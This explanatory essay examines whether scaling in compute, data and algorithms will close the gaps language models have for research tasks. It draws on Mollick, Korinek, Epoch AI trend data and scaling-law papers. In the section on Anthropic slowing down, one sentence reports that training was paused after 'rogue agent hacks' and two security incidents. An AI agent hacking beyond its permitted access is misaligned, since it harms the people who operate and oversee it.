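# Whether scaling will close the gaps in language models, and what that means for using them in research now

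## The claim that today's models are the weakest you will use

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. By adding one likely word after another, it produces answers, essays, code and mathematical derivations. OpenAI brought such programs to the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers in many fields now use them to search literature, clean data, label documents and check arguments.

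Researchers who run into a model's limits often hear that today's model is the worst they will ever use, so they shouldn't plan around its faults. Such a limit is a capability gap, meaning a task that a user needs done and that current models can't do, or can't do well enough. Whether the claim about future models is right affects ordinary decisions, such as whether someone with 40,000 archive documents to label should pay assistants now, give the job to a model and check its work heavily, or wait a year.

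### How developers build a model, and where they add scale

*Generative AI for Economic Research* (2023), by the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, is one of the standard introductions for researchers. It describes training in three steps. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model fragments of text and adjusts its parameters (the billions or trillions of numbers inside it) until it predicts the continuations better. After "the sky is", for example, the model should give "blue" and "cloudy" high probabilities. To predict well across terabytes of books, articles and web pages, it needs more than grammar, because the right continuation often depends on facts about the world.

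A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. If you ask its name, it may well respond with another question, because questions often follow questions in ordinary text. So the developer trains it on many examples of instructions paired with good responses, then has people compare its answers and trains it to give the kind they prefer. Korinek calls this last step noisy and partly blames it for the authoritative tone that models keep even when the content is false. All the training after pretraining is called post-training.

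Scale means the amount of computation, data and parameters that go into training a model, plus the computation it uses when answering. Developers can increase it in three ways. They can enlarge pretraining, which for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, already cost over $100 million in computing by an estimate Korinek cites. They can extend post-training, for instance with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Or they can let the finished model work longer on each question, using more "test-time compute". The "reasoning models" that arrived in September 2024, according to *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek 2025), combined the last two methods. Developers had used reinforcement learning to train them to write out intermediate steps and correct their own errors before answering. Agents, which are models that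 take many steps with tools to finish a task, followed within months.

### Mollick's rule and Korinek's forecast

The best-known wording of the claim comes from Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School. His book *Co-Intelligence* gives four rules for using AI, one of which is to assume that "this is the worst AI you will ever use" (Stanford Seed, 2024). In the interview accompanying Stanford Seed's list of the rules, Mollick gave a modest reason, that the technology was young and people were still building a lot of it. He expresses a firmer expectation in Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*, an article about the book, where he treats a stall as unlikely and picks linear and exponential growth as the two most likely futures.

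Thirty months later, Mollick (2026) wrote in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that the claim had stayed "literally true". Twenty models had held the world lead since GPT-4 lost it. By Mollick's count, 180 models now beat GPT-4 as it was at release, and nineteen of those run on a smartphone.

Korinek's version of the claim is a forecast based on growth in training compute. In the early draft, *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* (2023), Korinek hypothesised that advances would improve performance in all six of the research domains it covered: ideation, writing, background research, data analysis, coding and mathematics. In the journal version, Korinek told economists that their productivity gains would grow as the models improved. Training compute for leading models had doubled about every six months for a decade, which is a thousandfold increase every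 five years, and Korinek expected that growth to continue for several more years. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, size or data, linked that growth to better models. Korinek therefore advised economists to get to know even the abilities that did not yet work well, as a preview of the next generation.

The forecast is more useful than most because it came with a baseline. As of September 2023, Korinek rated language models as highly useful for eleven of 25 research tasks, useful under supervision for twelve, and experimental for only two, literature research and deriving equations. By August 2025, Korinek rated reasoning models as able to solve multi-step mathematical problems and formal proofs at PhD level. Agents could also produce in under an hour a literature review that used to take weeks, but they sometimes missed the most influential papers,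 especially in less established areas.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the reasoning behind both versions runs like this:

1. Compute and training data will keep growing.
2. More compute and data yield more capable models.
3. More capable models close the gaps that researchers care about, gaps in reliability included.
4. Users will receive the better models.

Conclusion: researchers should plan their work for better models than the ones they have.

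The argument needs all four. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole chain about 41%. (The premises are not equally doubtful, so the figure only illustrates how quickly confidence drains away.)

Korinek's article argues mainly for the first two. Most of the problems lie in the step to closed gaps, because "capability" usually means a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers need more specific qualities. One is reliability, which covers how consistently a model succeeds, how well it handles small changes in wording or setting, and how well it signals when it may fail. In the same August 2025 update that rated mathematics so highly, Korinek still warned of invented citations and statistics, mistakes that compound unnoticed through a chain of agents, and misapplied economic theory. Part of that list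 is now out of date. After testing Anthropic's newest model, Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses were no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations, and found them harder to describe.

The premise about access looked safest in 2024, when Mollick could tell Stanford Seed that no company had a secretly better model and that a child in Mozambique could use better AI than Goldman Sachs ran internally. A year later, Korinek reported premium subscriptions at $200 a month, ten times the standard price of the year before, and worried about unequal access. But according to Mollick, the cost of one correct answer on a set of science questions that regularly stump graduate students fell from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent, a factor of 750. So any fixed level of ability becomes cheap, while the newest level can become more expensive. Which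 price trend matters depends on whether closing the gap in question requires the newest level.

This conclusion also doesn't mean that anyone should wait for better models. Mollick (2026) argues in *The Overhang* that focusing only on future AI overlooks how much present models can do, which Mollick puts at weeks of human work when someone guides them properly.

### Three claims of different strength

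"The worst AI you will ever use" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The weak claim is that the best model available will not get worse. This is almost true by definition as long as developers keep offering their old models, because each release then only adds to the choice. Developers do withdraw models, which causes separate problems. Mollick's twenty changes of lead support a stronger claim, that the best model has improved often, but they concern only one overall ranking.

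The middle claim is that every given gap will narrow. The record does not clearly support this and may contradict it, and some of the best counterexamples come from Mollick. The post that declares the rule literally true also reports that AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematical problems while staying "quite a bad long-form writer". *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, from Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, explains that Mollick drafted the new book's chapters by hand partly because AI prose is dull and has obvious tells. An earlier post, *The Shape of AI*, cites a group of scientists who tried to map AI ability and found rapid gains in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory. Although one well-informed user's verdict on prose is weak evidence, and very slow narrowing is still narrowing, a claim about every gap is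 easy to cast doubt on because a single exception would disprove it.

Researchers don't need every gap in language models to close. An econometrician's work won't suffer if models never write good long-form fiction. A project depends on whether the particular gap that affects it will close far enough, and soon enough, to matter to the work. Judging that requires a standard the model must meet, a rate of improvement on the task itself, and a date by which the project needs the model to meet that standard.

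Suppose a historian needs old handwritten letters labelled with an error rate below 1% by the end of a two-year grant. During those two years, a dozen new models take the lead, each better overall than the last. The error rate on the letters falls from 8% to 5%, then 4%, and is 3% when the grant ends. The weak claim has held throughout, and even the middle claim has held for this gap, but the historian has waited two years and the error rate is still too high. Counting more new leaders would not have helped, because the count doesn't measure how fast errors on old handwriting fall or where they level off.

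Some evidence bears on the strong claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the longest tasks, in human working time, that models could complete with at least a 50% chance of success. Mollick reports that this length doubled eight times, from about four minutes to 17 hours, between GPT-4's release and the point in 2026 when METR's method could no longer keep up. That is one doubling every four or five months over roughly three years. If a model falls short only because a task is too long, such as a programming job that takes a skilled person a working week, the trend gives a fair reason to expect the gap to close within the year. But the trend is for a 50% success rate, so it doesn't show when models will be reliable enough for a researcher who needs the job done right 95% of the time.

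### Four kinds of gap

How likely a gap is to close also depends on what is missing.

Sometimes the gap is in knowledge. The facts exist in writing, but the model was not trained on them or did not retain them. An economist who asks for work on a policy adopted last month will get nothing reliable from a model whose training text stops a year earlier, and may get plausible references to papers that do not exist. A newer model helps, and so does adding a search tool to an existing one. By the end of 2024, *Large Language Models learn to collaborate and reason* (Korinek, 2024) already described search with citations as starting to become useful for current questions.

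With a missing skill, the model has everything it needs in front of it and cannot carry out the operation. In 2023 Korinek asked GPT-4 to derive the demand for two goods from a textbook utility function, [αx₁^ρ + (1−α)x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), in which α sets how much the consumer cares about the first good. GPT-4 found the first-order conditions correctly. Dividing one by the other should give

α/(1−α) · (x₁/x₂)^(ρ−1) = p₁/p₂,

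where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. GPT-4 dropped the factor α/(1−α). Its demand functions therefore contained no α, so that a consumer who cared almost only about the first good would buy the same basket as one who cared almost only about the second. When Korinek pointed out the slip, GPT-4 repaired it and made a new mistake in the following line. This is the gap that reasoning models went on to close, and they did it through post-training and test-time compute. The growth of pretraining compute, the trend Korinek had cited, gave no hint of the date.

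Inconsistent performance differs from a missing skill, because the model can do the task but does not do it reliably. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans of systems that do excellently on one prompt and are confidently wrong on another that is almost the same. A political scientist might have a language model label speeches as for or against a tariff, reword the instruction slightly, and find that some of the labels change. A higher average score in the next model would not by itself show that rewording had stopped changing the labels.

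Last, some information is not in any training text. Mollick's example, as Winsome Marketing retells it, concerns Cochrane reviews, the systematic summaries of medical trials. AI reproduced twelve work-years of reviewing in two days, with better accuracy than the human reviewers, but it could not email trial investigators for their unpublished data. Such problems accounted for less than 1% of the errors but still prevented full automation. More pretraining on existing text cannot supply unpublished data, but an agent with an email account and permission to use it might obtain the data if the investigators reply. When Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments and then asked whether it could start sending them records requests. Mollick stopped the experiment at about that point. To get the records, the model needed permission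 to send the requests and would then have had to wait for the local governments to respond.

A researcher can often identify the kind of gap with a simple test. If the model answers correctly once the missing document is pasted in, it lacked knowledge. If it doesn't, the researcher can ask the same question twenty times in slightly different words. Correct answers on some tries point to inconsistency, while none at all points to a missing skill. If nobody can find a document to paste in, the information may not exist as text.

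The test works less well on the gaps that Mollick ran into in November 2026. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to make an engaging version of a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week website with tests. The next was a children's game with bells to ring. Its explanations of why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered ignored what Auden had said about those poems. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had found none of them on its own. Mollick could not decide whether the cause was a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or poor instructions. If the model lacks judgment, a later one may have it, but no amount of training will supply Mollick's own idea of a good course, which has to be in the instructions.

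## Whether training compute and data will keep growing

Korinek's 2023 forecast assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every six months. It has grown slightly faster. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which means it has doubled every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute would grow 25-fold in two years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold, so the two-year increase would be between 16-fold and 36-fold.

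The trend is least certain over the last year or so, because the companies with the largest models mostly don't disclose their compute. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. On trend, the largest run should have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. Perhaps a developer did reach that level and didn't disclose it, or perhaps developers used their new chips for experiments and post-training instead of one very large run.

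OpenAI's total computing power is easier to follow, since the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that into a roughly 17-fold rise in computing power over two years. Much of that computing power goes to answering users rather than training, but OpenAI clearly had the means to stay close to the trend.

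### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

Epoch AI has also split the growth by source, using models from 2018 onward. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, trained for 1.53 times as long, and had chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training for a third, and faster chips for the rest. (The three factors multiply to 3.6, while total compute in that data grew 4.2 times a year, because many models lack a figure for one factor or another. The fivefold rate comes from a later starting date.)

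Training runs will probably stop getting longer before the other sources of growth end. A developer who starts a run commits to the methods of that day, and largely to its chips, while both keep improving elsewhere. Past some length, it is better to start later with better chips and methods. If the two together improve by a factor of e^g each year, a run of L years that must finish on a fixed date achieves effective compute proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 each year and algorithms by a factor of 3. This gives g = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

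The length of leading training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they will reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaces the lost growth when runs stop lengthening, training compute will grow about 3.6 times a year (5/1.4) instead of 5, or 13 times over two years instead of 25. Faster research would lower the limit. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best run would last less than six months.

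### Money

Developers can use more chips instead of longer training runs if they can afford the chips, and so far they can. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on the year before. The four expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in all of 2026. Microsoft trimmed its forecast by $5 billion, but because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

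Growth in training compute will be harder to sustain later in the decade, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute only tripled. This was possible because the leading labs held a modest share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

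For training compute to keep quadrupling every year at that point, the whole industry's computing power would have to quadruple every year too. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so spending would need to rise by a factor of 4/1.49 ≈ 2.7 annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of gross world product, so spending in 2029 would be roughly 6 or 7% of today's world economy. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

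This is a fairly convincing argument that growth will slow, but not that it will stop. A company that spends the same amount on chips every year still adds to its stock, and the newer chips are better.

### Electric power

Electricity mainly affects when chips can start running. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Chips perform about 40% more computation per watt each year. A lab that quadruples its computing power in a year therefore needs 4/1.4 ≈ 2.9 times the electricity, which is close to the yearly tripling that OpenAI reported.

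Companies need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, so most of the very large sites of 2028 are already under way. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s (Nvidia chips released in 2022 and now a common unit of computing capacity). Epoch AI found that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Two more doublings at that rate would bring it to 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by then. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the largest site's capacity will double only about every eleven months, and developers who want bigger training runs will have to spread them across several sites.

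### Chips

Chip supply seems to be the tightest physical limit at the moment. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint on the buildout in 2026, because manufacturers need years to add capacity. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need. Chip designers can't gain much by outbidding other industries. According to Epoch AI, in 2025 four of them already took more than 90% of the world's supply of both that memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

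Chip designers have also nearly run out of room to speed up chips by using fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and designers have done this three times, going from 32 bits to as few as 4, for a total speedup of about eight times. There is little or no room for another halving.

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. Manufacturers sell 2.5 times as much AI computing capacity each quarter as they did a year earlier, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Training compute has grown faster still, by a factor of five a year, because leading developers trained for longer and took a growing share of the chips. Neither can go on indefinitely, so growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year looks like a better guess for the end of the decade than growth of five times.

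### Human-written text

For years, many people expected text to be the first input to run out. The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, first published in 2022 and revised in 2024. It estimates the text on the indexed web from the number of pages and the average amount of text per page, then lowers the total for poor and duplicated text and raises it because a model can usefully read good text more than once. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper also projects the size of training sets from past growth and from the amount of text that future compute could use. It projects that demand will catch up with supply between 2026 and 2032, dates that Longterm Wiki, a reference site, still lists.

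The same group had already revised its forecast once. In 2022 it thought high-quality text would probably run out before 2026, but by 2024 it was clear that carefully filtering web pages and training on the same text repeatedly could extend the supply more than the group had assumed.

The revised dates seem reasonable on a rough check. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the estimated stock. If developers split extra compute evenly between larger models and more text, the text they need grows with the square root of compute, which at current rates means by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace, training sets would grow from an eighth of the stock to all of it in a little over two and a half years, around the end of 2027.

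So the forecast window has opened, and developers have not stopped. They have found other things to train on.

The easiest option is to repeat text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained models on limited amounts of text, varying the number of passes. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. The benefit then shrank, and after about 40 passes further repetition didn't help. The 300 trillion estimate already allows for repetition, so this doesn't extend it. A fifth pass also doesn't help a historian whose subject appears in only a few digitised documents, because the model has already seen those documents and there are no others.

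Developers can also use synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training. The Qwen team used earlier models to extract text from scanned documents and to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code. Synthetic data can make a fact easier to learn by presenting it in several forms. It can't add facts that the model writing it had neither learned nor been given, and it can pass on that model's mistakes.

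Relying too heavily on model-generated text is also risky. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The experiment was harsher than normal practice because each model learned mostly or entirely from the previous one's text. Developers keep the human text and filter what they add, which avoids most of the damage. The early loss of rare material is still relevant to researchers, who often work on such material.

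Reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check eases the data limit most, because it needs problems instead of prose. A model can attempt a single mathematics problem thousands of times, so a developer can use a great deal of compute on very little human text. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it had put a pretrained model through this kind of training without any worked solutions by people. The share of problems that the model, R1-Zero, solved in a single attempt on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

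The method stops helping where no program can check the answer. A computer can test a proof or a piece of code, but nobody has written a program that reliably tests whether a reading of a poem is perceptive. This probably explains part of the contrast Mollick noticed between superhuman mathematics and poor long-form prose. The method also needs the model to succeed sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a batch of 64 attempts has only a 6% chance of containing a correct one, and the other batches contain no correct attempt to strengthen. Developers therefore have to supply problems near the edge of what the model can already do, and harder ones as it improves.

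The premise that data will keep growing is doubtful if "data" means human-written text, but fairly safe if it includes tasks with automatic checks. Which kind of data matters depends on the research, and an applied mathematician is in a much better position here than an ethnographer.

### Getting the same result from less compute

Even if compute stopped growing, models would probably still improve, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less of it. This algorithmic progress includes better filtering of training text, better training procedures, and designs in which each token passes through only part of the model. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, so a result that took 900 units two years ago takes about 100 today. The estimate has a wide range, from a factor of two to a factor of six.

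The gains from more compute and better efficiency multiply. Using five times the compute three times as efficiently is equivalent to using 15 times the compute with last year's methods. The table applies this to the limits described above.

| Training compute over the next two years | Raw increase | Equivalent increase, with algorithms improving 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 5× a year | 25× | 225× |
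| Runs stop getting longer (3.6× a year) | 13× | about 115× |
| Grows only as fast as chip sales (2.5× a year) | 6× | about 56× |
| Stays flat | 1× | 9× |

The bottom row matters most to anyone who fears or hopes that progress will stop when funding runs out. It is probably too optimistic, because algorithmic progress also uses compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes labs devoting a lot of their compute to experiments that compare training recipes before they risk a long and expensive run. Fewer new chips would mean fewer experiments. But AI systems that help with the research speed up progress, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that METR thinks they already account for much of Anthropic's recent speed-up. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

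Grok 4 suggests that a model's quality depends on more than training compute and data. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements.

### Slowing down on purpose

All of this assumes that developers want to go as fast as they can, but Anthropic, one of the leading developers, now says it doesn't. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused general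 release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported an earlier interruption, when Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents in July.

Amodei calls the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But at fivefold a year, training compute grows by only about 20% in six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, expects an even smaller effect on what AI can do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimate that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and thinks this slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research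 continues during the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time to post-train them, as it might have done anyway.

Another of Anthropic's measures could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping up this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their rough agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

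Researchers can't use these estimates to predict when the next Claude will be released. Pretraining comes early in a model's development, so a six-week delay there could push back the release by almost as long, even if it barely changes when the field as a whole reaches a given milestone. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the models already on sale are unaffected. The pause on general release is harder to plan around than the pretraining delay, because it has no end date and can hold back a model that Anthropic has already trained.

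## How more compute becomes more capability

The belief that more compute makes better models comes largely from a regularity that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. At each point in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large sample. A loss of 2 means that the right token typically got a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every right token a probability of 100%.

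The loss fell along a power law:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

L is the loss and C is the training compute, assuming the developer picks the best model size for that budget. C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the developer splits text into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and the amount of text (0.095). The law for compute held over a hundred-millionfold range. The network's shape, such as its depth or width, had little effect on the loss.

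With an exponent of 0.05, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Even if compute kept growing fivefold a year, that increase would take between eight and nine years.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero, because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training will reveal whether a particular writer followed "the sky is" with "blue" or "cloudy". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put this floor into the formula after training over 400 models:

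L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. A and B scale these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The paper's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

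Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues advised raising both equally, by about 3.2 times each, and traced much of the disagreement to the earlier group's use of one training schedule for runs of every length. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the better split was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much compute for small models and up to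 4 times as much for large ones.

The constants that Hoffmann's group published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's group had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that another popular way of fitting these laws is biased even on noise-free data. Using published figures for Meta's Llama 3, they estimated that this bias would waste about $1.4 million of compute. These errors matter to someone planning a training run, but they don't cast doubt on the finding that loss falls smoothly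 with scale.

The corrected formula also shows that a small fall in total loss can be a large fall in the part above the floor, which is the only part that scaling can reduce. It puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.974, which is 0.157 above the floor of 1.817. Ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and training text, would lower the total loss by less than 3%, to 1.921, but would cut the part above the floor by about a third, to 0.104. Halving that part would take roughly 50 times the compute.

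### Why a small fall in loss can matter a great deal

Researchers who use a model care whether its answers are right, but accuracy doesn't change in proportion to loss. Suppose a model answers a five-option multiple-choice question by picking the option it finds most probable. If it gives the right option a probability of 24% and the top wrong option 25%, a slight improvement can swap the two and make its answer right. When many questions are about equally hard, many of these swaps happen within a narrow range of loss. The model mostly guesses when its loss is above that range and is mostly right when its loss is below it, so a plot of accuracy against loss is S-shaped.

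Suppose a model's loss on some task starts at 1.10 and falls with an exponent of 0.05, and that accuracy equals 1/(1 + e^(20(L−1))). (The 20, which makes the curve steep, is invented for the example.)

| Training compute | Loss on the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.10 | 12% |
| 10× | 0.98 | 60% |
| 100× | 0.87 | 93% |
| 1,000× | 0.78 | 99% |

A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 29%, but it cuts errors by a factor of more than 70. Most of the improvement comes in the first two tenfold increases. A user who started at a higher loss of 1.5 would have seen almost no correct answers before or after the first tenfold increase, and might have concluded that scale didn't help.

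### Forecasting accuracy from compute

Developers use this link to forecast how a large model will do before they pay for it. They first estimate its loss from its size and training text, then convert the loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this with sixteen small models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They fitted a formula of Hoffmann's form to each model's loss on the correct answers to a test, and then fitted an S-shaped curve:

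Accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L−L₀))) + b

Here b is the accuracy of a model that has learned nothing about the task, a is how far accuracy can rise above that, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. The group then forecast the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which together took over 100 times as much compute as all the small ones. The forecasts were within two percentage points on four of the eight tests, and the average error across all eight was about four points.

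Either half of the forecast can be wrong. On an easy set of school science questions, the estimate of loss was 13% too high for the smaller target model and 16% too high for the larger, which made the accuracy forecasts too low. Loss forecasts are often much more accurate. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, cite one that extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run it used and had an error of 0.2% for a 25-billion-parameter model. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's forecasts got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target grew.

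According to the review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a given loss corresponds to a given level of capability, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. But developers rarely keep the data the same from one generation to the next, and they seldom publish their losses, so researchers outside the labs can't simply use last year's curve to predict next year's accuracy.

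Loss predicts accuracy less reliably than compute predicts loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined experiments from only two earlier projects and found tasks on which performance got worse before it got better, jumped suddenly, or followed no trend. In most cases, performance followed no predictable law. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. The two projects may share a bias, but it is still sensible to check that a task has a trend before relying on one.

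Some tasks only appear to lack a trend because every small model scores close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models hints, such as part of a worked solution or a solution with some words covered. With enough hints, even small models got some answers right, and accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of hinting and the size of the model. The group fitted a trend to both and used it to estimate what a much larger model would score without hints. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from models with at most a thousandth of that compute was 13 points too low, while a forecast using hints, here supplied by a stronger model, was within 3 points. Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

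It may be possible to forecast accuracy directly from compute, without forecasting loss first. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue that forecasting in two steps compounds the errors of each. They fitted −log(accuracy) as a simple power law in compute and forecast twelve tests with an average error of two points. Bhagia and colleagues had tried to forecast accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training text, and missed by over 30 points. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Krajewski and colleagues forecast at most 6.7 times beyond the compute of their fitted runs and left out models that scored near chance, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter target used about 200 times the compute of their largest small model.

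More pretraining compute generally yields more capability. Developers can often forecast the gain a modest distance ahead on tests where scores improve smoothly with compute, but the evidence supports much less confidence in forecasts for an arbitrary research task several model generations away.

### Reinforcement learning

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas describe pretraining, but reinforcement learning now accounts for many of the abilities that researchers notice, including long chains of reasoning and the use of tools. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) finding out how it scales. They trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the share of attempts that succeeded on a thousand problems kept out of training. With simpler symbols, their formula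 is:

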